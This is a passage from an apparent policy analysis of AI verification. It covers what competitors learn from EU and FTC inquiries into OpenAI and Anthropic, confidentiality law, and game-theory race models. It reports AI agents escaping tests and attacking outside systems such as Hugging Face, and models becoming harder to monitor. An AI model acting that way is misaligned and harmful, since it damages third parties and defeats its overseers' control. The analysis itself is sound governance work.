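Out of 100 developers in this position, 20 would be close to the capability, and 12 of them would face an inquiry. So would 8 of the other 80. Of the 20 inquiries, 12 therefore concern a developer that really is close, and a rival that hears of one should raise its estimate from 20% to 60%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

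chance after an inquiry = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%

A rival also learns something when a developer faces no inquiry. Of the 80 developers that face none, 8 are close to the capability, so the rival should lower its estimate to 10%, provided it would have heard of any inquiry. If half of all inquiries stay secret, hearing of none lowers the estimate only to about 16%, but news of an inquiry still raises it to 60%. A regulator that keeps most of its inquiries secret gives rivals fewer occasions to learn something, but they learn just as much from each leak.

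How much competitors learn from an inquiry depends on how much more likely one is when the developer is close to the capability, and that depends on what prompts the regulator to act. In the second row of the table, accidents and complaints lead to an inquiry almost as often when the developer is far from the capability as when it is close, because a developer with ordinary models can also have an accident.

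| What prompts an inquiry | Chance of one if the developer is close | Chance if it is not | Rival's estimate after an inquiry | Estimate after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a dangerous capability | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| An accident or a complaint | 30% | 25% | 23% | 19% |
| One of the above, and the rival considers both equally likely | 45% | 17.5% | 39% | 14% |
| Nothing: the regulator questions every developer | 100% | 100% | 20% | Does not arise |

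A rival can infer something about how carefully a developer contains its models from an inquiry after an accident. But the inquiry adds little if the accident was already public, because the rival will have drawn its conclusions from the accident itself. A complaint is even weaker evidence, since the person who made it may have a grudge or work for a competitor.

The timing of an inquiry can help a rival guess which row applies. An inquiry that opens a week after a publicized accident probably concerns the accident. One that opens just before a major release, with no known accident, looks more like a response to the model's abilities. But a regulator may take months to act, or act for several reasons, so the guess can easily be wrong.

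### Questions, findings, people and buildings

A rival can learn more from a regulator's questions than from the news of an inquiry. A general question, such as how a developer protects its models from theft, follows from the law and could go to any developer. A question about a particular model or week implies that the regulator already has some information. A rival that sees only the topics of the questions can work out which issues concern the regulator, but usually not what information it has.

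Published findings contain the most detail, but the developer and the investigator normally decide what to leave out. METR's August report on the attack on Hugging Face described how the agents exchanged messages in enough detail for competitors to check their own systems for the same weakness, but it revealed much less about OpenAI's training methods. Competitors can also read the allegations in a lawsuit, such as California's against OpenAI, but not the documents behind them.

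Records that an agency releases on request are a further source, and the law on confidentiality decides how useful they are.

Lawyers, auditors and evaluators often work for several developers, either in turn or at once. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws public lessons from private letters sent by the European Union's AI regulator. His firm represents several providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU. He says the regulator expects providers to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or complied in another way. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable category, received additional questions. The article reveals none of the recipients' secrets, but it lets developers that got no letter prepare for one, which is probably good for compliance.

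Evaluators are in a more delicate position because they may work with competing companies. METR, for example, is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. A contract can forbid its staff to pass on documents, but they will still remember what they saw. If they found an unpublished weakness at one company, they would sensibly look for it at the other, which might guess from a pointed question what had happened at the first. Employees who help answer a regulator and later join a competitor will also remember what they learned.

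Activity at a site is the crudest of these signals. If inspectors arrive at a data centre with measuring equipment, a competitor could infer that the site matters to the verifier, and satellite images might show its rough size. Some checks could also interrupt service. For example, a competitor that is also a customer might notice the memory test in Cankaya's scheme, though it couldn't easily tell this from an ordinary fault.

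### The European Union's requests for information

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the AI Act, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. That date comes from Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right because news outlets had reported the requests by the 26th.

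The European Commission's requests about AI developers' security practices became public through Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A second set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

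Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received the security questions, but she named none. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received them. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the two topics on 1 September and again gave no names.

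At this stage a competitor could learn what the Commission considered important and that the Commission was willing to use its new powers quickly, but could infer almost nothing about any one developer. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had left out some providers after months of close dialogue with them. Even if a competitor knew that a certain company had received no letter, it couldn't tell whether the Commission was unconcerned about that company or was already talking to it every week.

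The Commission first named companies on 9 October, 46 days after it sent the letters. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that it had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, which she didn't name. This can't have surprised most competitors much, because both American companies had announced in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters, reports that both had told the Commission about the accidents before they told the public.

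How binding the letters were is less clear than most headlines suggested. dpa called them binding, and according to Euractiv companies have a legal duty to answer. But Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", and a company risks a fine for not answering only after a second request. The Commission can also demand information by formal decision, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* says it was not public which form the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic took. A rival would want to know, because a formal decision would suggest that the Commission was losing patience.

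In a further round of questions, the Commission asked about the accidents directly. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November what Virkkunen had told four journalists in Lisbon. The Commission had written to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday to ask how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies, and not only these two, sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

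According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and requested information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The last question is the most useful to a competitor, because it shows that the Commission takes those reports seriously and may soon ask other companies the same question. Competitors still can't tell whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest models really are harder to monitor, since the Commission was asking about reports and the answers are confidential.

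In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who were not supposed to discuss the matter. They said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They also said that it had asked about the incidents in October, earlier than Virkkunen's account in Lisbon implies. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

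If the European Commission opens proceedings, competitors may learn more about the law than about OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Act mainly covers models on the market, so specialists doubt that it applies to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. But a Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a second argument, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Proceedings could show whether either argument is legally sound, which every developer with European customers needs to know.

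### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, had been investigating AI companies for some time before the public knew. The New York Post broke the story on 30 September, and the agency confirmed it the same day. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start to "this summer", and the Post, as quoted in Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), said the investigation had been under way for months. A competitor would have been wrong to take the lack of news over the summer as a sign that the agency had no concerns.

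The FTC named OpenAI and Anthropic and referred to "other" AI companies. An official told ABC News that the investigation concerned unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) describes the investigation as coming amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

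Two weeks later, on 15 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency confirmed this, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the subpoenas had gone out the day before. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. They covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and the agency reportedly also wanted testimony from senior executives.

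Both companies named in the demands had publicly admitted that their models attacked outsiders, so the second row of the table fits this case much better than the first. Rivals had little reason to conclude that either company was closer to a dangerous capability than they had thought. They could learn more from the agency's interest in marketing materials. A developer that advertises its models as safe could infer that the agency might compare any AI company's advertisements with its internal records. Rivals could not learn the details of what the agency asked or what the companies handed over.

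Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency intended to send demands to third-party AI companies later. A competitor that receives one will know what the FTC wants from it and can reasonably guess what the FTC wanted from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also extends to METR. Evaluators hold confidential material from several developers, so a demand for METR's files could give the agency a combined set of what the developers had disclosed separately. The agency would have to protect that material, but a developer deciding how much to show an evaluator now has to consider that the agency might see it too.

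### What confidentiality law protects

In both cases the public learned that an inquiry existed and what it was about, but not what the companies answered. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. They may request only data that they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not stop a commissioner from announcing that a request was sent or naming who received it. The EU's separate law on public access to documents also lets the Commission withhold papers whose release would harm a company's commercial interests or an ongoing investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

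In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, including a company's competitors. The law professor Margaret Kwoka analysed the request logs of several federal agencies for her article *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) and found that businesses, not journalists or watchdog groups, made most of the requests at a number of them. Companies asked the Food and Drug Administration for reports of inspections at other companies' factories, and specialised firms collected such records in bulk to resell them. A drug maker can use an inspection report to find out where a competitor has manufacturing problems and what inspectors have lately been looking for.

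Since then, companies have found it easier to keep their information out of such records. The Act exempts confidential commercial information, and courts had long required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped that requirement and ruled against a newspaper that wanted to know how much individual shops earned from food stamps. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

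A developer's test results and compute records would normally meet that standard. The FTC's governing law also exempts from disclosure documents that companies are compelled to hand over in an investigation. A competitor's request for OpenAI's answers would therefore almost certainly fail.

The exemption for commercial information covers what came from the company, but much of an inspection report is the inspector's own work. An agency can also withhold the inspector's work while an investigation is open, but the reason for withholding it weakens once the investigation ends. If AI inspections became as common as drug factory inspections, the trade in inspection reports that Kwoka describes could develop for AI too, with the developers' figures blacked out and the inspectors' criticisms left in.

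Competitors cannot use public records requests to get California's most sensitive reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. Developers can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In the published version they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the full text for five years. A competitor can therefore learn that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

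These rules don't cover the fact that an inquiry exists, so competitors can still draw conclusions from it. When officials have wanted to keep a plan secret, as with the EU's possible proceedings, someone has told a reporter.

### When the check itself does harm

In the cases so far, the verifier has been a regulator, and rivals have learned only the information that got out. Between states, the verifier is often the rival itself. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is very expensive and an agreement could leave both sides better off.

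Monitoring has to be thorough enough to catch cheating, but inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons will also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model one state may arm in secret, and the other can reward it for not doing so. Leaving aside that later gains count for less, the first state keeps the agreement if:

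chance that cheating comes to light × value of the reward ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating

Suppose the largest reward the second state can offer is worth 10. A secret arms programme costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success in each period, and success would be worth 60 more than getting caught. The right-hand side is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. If spies alone would notice a failed attempt 30% of the time, the probability of discovering cheating is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%, because a successful programme soon becomes obvious. The left-hand side is 0.37 × 10 = 3.7, which is less than 5, so the first state cheats. If inspectors raise the 30% to 50%, the left-hand side becomes 5.5 and the first state complies.

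These numbers are hypothetical, and they cover only half of the problem. The inspections also have to be safe for the state that admits them. If they expose so much that the inspecting state could gain more from attacking than from keeping the agreement, it will break the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, and according to Coe and Vaynman, often no such level exists.

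Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and other governments were never convinced that it had permanently given up its weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide by then, but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. These governments' remaining doubts contributed to the 2003 war.

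A developer that turns an auditor away may be hiding a violation or protecting a training method that took a year to develop. When innocent developers have good reasons to refuse, observers learn little from a refusal, just as they learn little from an inquiry that one developer is about as likely to face as another. Observers who treat a refusal as a sign of guilt are assuming that an innocent developer would have let the inspectors in.

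The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Political scientists ask how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. States managed to limit long-range missiles, which are easy to recognise and have few uses. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are much harder to tell apart, since a reactor can supply a power grid or a weapons programme. But the field is specialised, so states could admit inspectors without showing them much else. During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons, which resemble ordinary space equipment and belong to a technology with many other uses.

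AI compute looks like another of the difficult cases. The same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector in a large data centre is surrounded by computers doing work for banks, hospitals and government departments. Technical work on verification may ease the first problem. If power measurements and network taps can reliably distinguish training from inference, as early laboratory results suggest, verifiers will have less need to look inside data centres. AI compute would then be more like warships, which have much in common with civilian ships but are easy to tell apart from them. Between the world wars, states could limit their largest warships because spies could count them without inspections.

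### From states to companies

The argument about states applies only in part to companies. A state can refuse inspectors and accept the consequences, whereas a company under a regulator's authority can delay, sue or leave the market, but can't simply refuse. A developer whose training method leaks may lose its lead, which is serious, but less so than the invasion a state may fear. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspecting side is also the rival and can use whatever it sees, while a rival company has to wait for information to leak from the regulator, the auditor or the developer's staff. Confidentiality law can keep a regulator's findings from competitors in a way that no treaty could have kept inspectors' findings in Iraq from the United States.

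In other respects, companies are worse off than states. Engineers change employers far more often than weapons designers change countries, and evaluators and law firms work for direct competitors at the same time. Companies can also lose from an inspection that finds nothing wrong. Coe and Vaynman report that Great Britain resisted inspections between the wars because it feared exposing weaknesses in its forces. A developer has a similar motive if it has let investors and customers believe it is at the frontier and an inspection would show that it is a year behind.

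The comparison with states is much closer when the regulator and the developer are on opposite sides of an international rivalry. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. The EU has also sent requests to Chinese companies. The American and Chinese governments may doubt that the AI Office will keep what companies tell it confidential, despite Article 78. If so, both a company and its government have a reason to disclose as little as possible.

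## What race models predict when rivals learn more

News of an inquiry can change a rival's estimate of how advanced a developer is, and the rival could respond in different ways. If it learns that it is behind, it might cut its testing to catch up, or decide that it can't catch up and stop taking risks. Economists and political scientists have studied this choice with game-theory models, in which each developer picks whatever gives it the best outcome given what the others do. A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

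The results below are proofs and calculations about imaginary developers. They can show which facts about a race matter and in which direction, but not how large any effect is among real AI companies.

### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed the model that several later ones build on. Teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out the details. A team's capability c is how fast it could work without any precautions, and is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

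If a team wins and no disaster follows, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The solutions for two teams are short. The last two columns of the table give the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, in two hypothetical races.

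| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk if μ = 2 and e = 1 | Disaster risk if μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | μ ÷ 2e | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | c ÷ (1 + e) | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | lead in capability ÷ e | 42% | 67% |

If neither of two teams knows its own or its rival's capability, each has an even chance of winning. When capabilities vary widely, a small cut in safety rarely changes the result, so neither team gains much by making it. A team that knows only its own capability will skimp on safety if it is weak, because it would otherwise probably lose. A strong team can take precautions and still probably win.

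When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety just low enough that the other team has no reason to overtake it. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.7. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the laggard couldn't overtake it even with no safety, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader could be perfectly safe if its lead were 1 or more.

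The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* calls it surprising that information increases the risks. In the first race in the table, risk rises with each increase in information. In the second, where enmity is lower, risk is lower when developers know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. The comparison between these two levels of information is the one that matters for verification, because developers already know a good deal about their own capabilities and regulators can't remove that knowledge.

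The number of competitors also affects the risk. With μ = 2, e = 1 and all capabilities public, Bova and colleagues' formula gives a risk of 42% for two teams and 67% for five, because the leader of a larger field usually has a rival close behind it.

### Far apart or close together

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology, and the chance of winning depends on the lead in score and on a number m, the decisiveness of the race:

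chance of winning = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−m × lead in score)]

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time if m = 2, 77% if m = 6 and 98% if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

In race models, making capabilities public can increase or reduce safety, depending on how close the rivals turn out to be. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard gains little by neglecting safety, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If they learn that they are close, they sacrifice safety to get ahead.

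Which effect is stronger depends mainly on the race's decisiveness (m). Public information is more dangerous than private information in a very decisive race with high enmity, but safer in a race where luck matters more. In an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, publishing everyone's capabilities reduces the risk only when m is below about 6.

The switch happens because danger comes from pairs of rivals with nearly equal capabilities when information is public, but from pairs in which both sides are weak when it is private. Two random capabilities differ by less than a tenth of the possible range 19% of the time, but both fall in the bottom tenth only 1% of the time. As luck becomes more important, however, close rivals who can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because cutting safety no longer gains them much. Rivals who know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

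Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high once developers know what works. Frontier AI seems closer to the later stage, since the leading companies use similar methods. American officials also found that GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's restricted models, so at least two developers were close. If decisiveness and enmity are both high, publishing capabilities would make matters worse. But a company that comes second can still sell its model, so its enmity may be much lower than that of a state that fears military defeat.

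The historical examples in the article are suggestive but don't test the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. According to the model, open knowledge of this gap should have reduced the pressure to rush, yet the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Building more missiles isn't the same as neglecting safety, so the example doesn't refute the model, but it supports it only weakly.

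A race can also be dangerous when everyone knows that one rival is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state deploys a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it may gamble on the unsafe technology to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, narrowing the gap between two teams that know each other's capabilities never makes the race safer.

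A regulator considering whether to publish a ranking of developers has a different developer to worry about under each model. It is the leader with a close rival under one, and under the other a capable and hostile runner-up that might become more cautious if it caught up.

### Why a rival has to see the stop

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor chooses its level of safety only once, but real developers can watch one another and react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop their technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at a rate of λ per unit of time, called the hazard. Once both have stopped, the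 risk ends and they keep earning money from the technology they have built.

Suppose the firms have reached a point where going further isn't worth the risk, even to gain a lead over a rival that has stopped. If firm A stops and firm B sees it, B has no reason to continue. A can work this out in advance, so it knows that if it stops, B will too. If both firms are rational, each knows the other is rational, and both see every stop immediately, neither will go beyond this point in any equilibrium, even without a treaty or penalties.

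This works only if the rival can see the stop. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay averaging 1/ω, where ω is the news rate. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving and remains exposed to a disaster the rival may cause.

In their numerical example, firms discount future profits at a rate of r = 0.1 and the hazard is λ = 1. A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.5, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate of β = 0.25. In multiples of current yearly-style profit flow, a joint stop is worth 1 ÷ r = 10. Racing forever is worth 1 ÷ (r + λ − α + β) = 1.18, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 1 ÷ (r + λ + β) = 0.74. Endless racing is an equilibrium if the news rate is below

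ω̄ = rα ÷ (λ − α + β) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75 = 1/15

which means an average delay of more than 15 units of time. Both firms would then be much better off if they stopped together, but neither wants to be the one that stops unnoticed, and a disaster is certain in the end. A joint stop is also an equilibrium at these delays, so slow news makes endless racing possible but not inevitable. With faster news than this, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm may still hold out for a while in the hope that the other will go first.

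A delay of 15 is very long in this example, because a disaster occurs after an average of 1 unit of time when both firms race. At the threshold, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before a disaster, but stopping first is still marginally worthwhile because 10 is so much larger than 1.18. Firms with less to gain from a joint stop would need faster news.

### How faster news can hurt

The firms in that example know that they are both rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each fears the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it sees. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, so odds of 0.09 mean a probability of about 8%.

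Two firms that distrust each other can still agree on a date and both stop then. But each will be tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. This is dangerous if confirmation takes a long time, because the firm may cause a disaster while it keeps racing. If confirmation comes quickly, waiting for it adds little risk, so both firms prefer to wait before stopping, and the agreement collapses.

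The table shows what their formulas give for the same example, with an 8% chance that the rival is rational. Each figure is again a multiple of current profit.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first, without an agreed date | Race forever | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Rational firms can stop on an agreed date |
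| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Stopping first is just worthwhile |

Cutting the average delay from 4 to 1 removes the only way these firms had to stop. Cutting it further to 0.5 gives them a new way, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow soon. The improvement is small at first. At a delay of 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%.

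They call this level of trust intermediate, but it is low by ordinary standards. In the example, faster news can remove every chance of stopping only if each firm thinks there is a chance of about 7% to 12% that its rival is rational. At higher levels of trust, being the first to stop becomes worthwhile before the agreed date breaks down. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational and the average delay is 0.5, two rational firms race forever less than 1% of the time in every equilibrium. Other numbers would change these limits, but faster news seems to do harm only when firms have very little trust in each other.

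### When pacing can last

An irreversible stop is a poor description of the AI industry, because a developer that stops training can start again next week. A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can choose any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold there is a risk, which continues even during a pause until safety catches up. Pacing means developing at speed g, as fast as safety improves.

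Two cutoffs divide the possible races into three regions. The figures in the table assume that the hazard is constant above the threshold, and that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. As before, α measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's capability lowers it.

| Hazard λ | In this example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing; two firms that start level at the threshold can't keep pacing |
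| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing, depending on what the firms expect of each other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; racing regardless of circumstances is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, even two firms that trusted each other completely would rather race. The upper cutoff is larger because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival keeps growing. If the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, a leading firm will slow down for a time without waiting for its rival.

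In the middle region, both firms are better off if both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, risk rises with distance above the threshold and the leader faces a rival determined to race. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races too. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but a firm interested only in profit would still race.

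Pacing is also harder when the firms are unequal. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower races until it draws level, while the leader may slow down to let it catch up. The leader has to give up its lead, and it prefers to race forever if safety is too far behind. A company that is a year ahead may therefore reject an agreement that two equal companies would consider fair.

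Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Firms facing a hazard of 0.8 would then move from the middle region to the one where pacing no longer depends on what they expect of each other.

### The longest lag that still sustains pacing

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. The detection lag is the time rivals take to learn that a developer has changed its behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh give it a fixed length, L. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has stopped pacing, then races forever. A firm that cheats can race for L units of time before its rival reacts, which gives it a lasting lead of L × (1 − g).

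Their Proposition 4 gives the longest lag at which cheating still doesn't pay, called L*. The example uses the same numbers as before and a discount rate of r = 3. Three quantities are needed:

- k1 = r − α + βg + λ = 1.5 + λ. This is the rate at which the expected value of future profits shrinks for a firm that races while its rival paces.
- k2 = r − α + β + λ = 2 + λ. This is the same rate when both firms race.
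- P = 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)] = 0.4. This is the value of pacing forever.

With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

B(L) = 1/k1 − (1/k1 − 1/k2) × exp(−k1 × L)

It starts at 1/k2 when the rival notices at once and rises towards 1/k1 as the lag grows. Setting it equal to P and solving for the lag gives

L* = −ln[(1/k1 − P) ÷ (1/k1 − 1/k2)] ÷ k1

where ln is the natural logarithm. For λ = 0.8, k1 is 2.3 and k2 is 2.8. Cheating is worth 0.357 if the rival notices at once, which is less than 0.4, and 0.435 if it never notices, which is more. The expression in square brackets is 0.0348 ÷ 0.0776 = 0.448. Its logarithm is −0.803, so L* = 0.803 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.35. At a lag of 1, cheating would be worth 0.427 and pacing would fail.

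| Hazard λ | Value of cheating if the rival notices at once | Value if it never notices | Longest lag L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

Firms can tolerate a longer delay in detecting cheating when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats also endangers its own profits. Fast detection matters most when the danger is only slightly greater than the minimum needed for pacing. This is a problem for verifiers because the races that need the fastest checks look the least alarming.

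The lags are in the model's own units of time, not months or years. A discount rate of 3 means that profit one unit of time from now is worth about 5% of the same profit today. Converting 0.35 into months would require estimating all five parameters for real developers, which Fudenberg and Koh don't attempt.

In Proposition 4, L is how long a firm's new model stays internal before it becomes visible, earns money and creates risk, so it isn't simply the interval between audits. An auditor would shorten the rivals' wait to learn about the model but not the developer's wait for revenue. Fudenberg and Koh argue that an embedded evaluator could reduce or eliminate the gap between internal progress and public observation, and so make pacing possible in more cases. This is plausible, because the temptation to cheat comes from the time before the rival reacts. But they don't work out a version in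 which observation and profit have different delays.

If the same limit applied to audits, the interval between visits and the time taken to report would together have to stay within it. Suppose an auditor visits every 0.3 units of time and takes another 0.1 to report. A developer that speeds up just after a visit goes unnoticed for 0.4, which is over the limit of 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8. The report also has to reach the rivals. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI forbids it to publish results on internal-only models, so its work on those models can't shorten the lag for OpenAI's competitors, however quickly it finds a problem.

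The assumption that risk begins at deployment is also doubtful. The research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face did so before OpenAI released it. If internal models are dangerous, a secret race creates risk from the start. That risk might deter a developer from cheating, but a disaster could also happen before anyone detected the violation.

### What the models assume

The models disagree about information partly because they mean different things by it.

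| Model | Competitors | What a rival can learn | When a disaster can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | How capable the others are | Once, when the winner uses its AI |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two | How capable the other is | Once, when the winner uses the technology; in an extension, the loser's safety also counts |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Two | Whether the other has stopped for good | At any time while one of them is still developing |
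| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two | How fast the other has been developing | At any time while the leader's deployed capability is above the safety threshold |

In the first two models, a team learns where its rival stands but can't make its own behaviour depend on whether the rival behaves well, so the knowledge can only change how much the team thinks it would gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, because it can learn what the rival is doing. A report that a developer is keeping to an agreed speed therefore affects rivals differently from a report that it has nearly caught up, even if both come from the same audit.

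Three of the four models have only two competitors. Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument for immediate stopping in *Racing to Ruin* also works with more firms if each sees the others stop. They don't show this for delayed news or for pacing. With five developers, a single one that doubts the danger or can hide its progress may make the other four speed up, so results for two firms are probably too optimistic.

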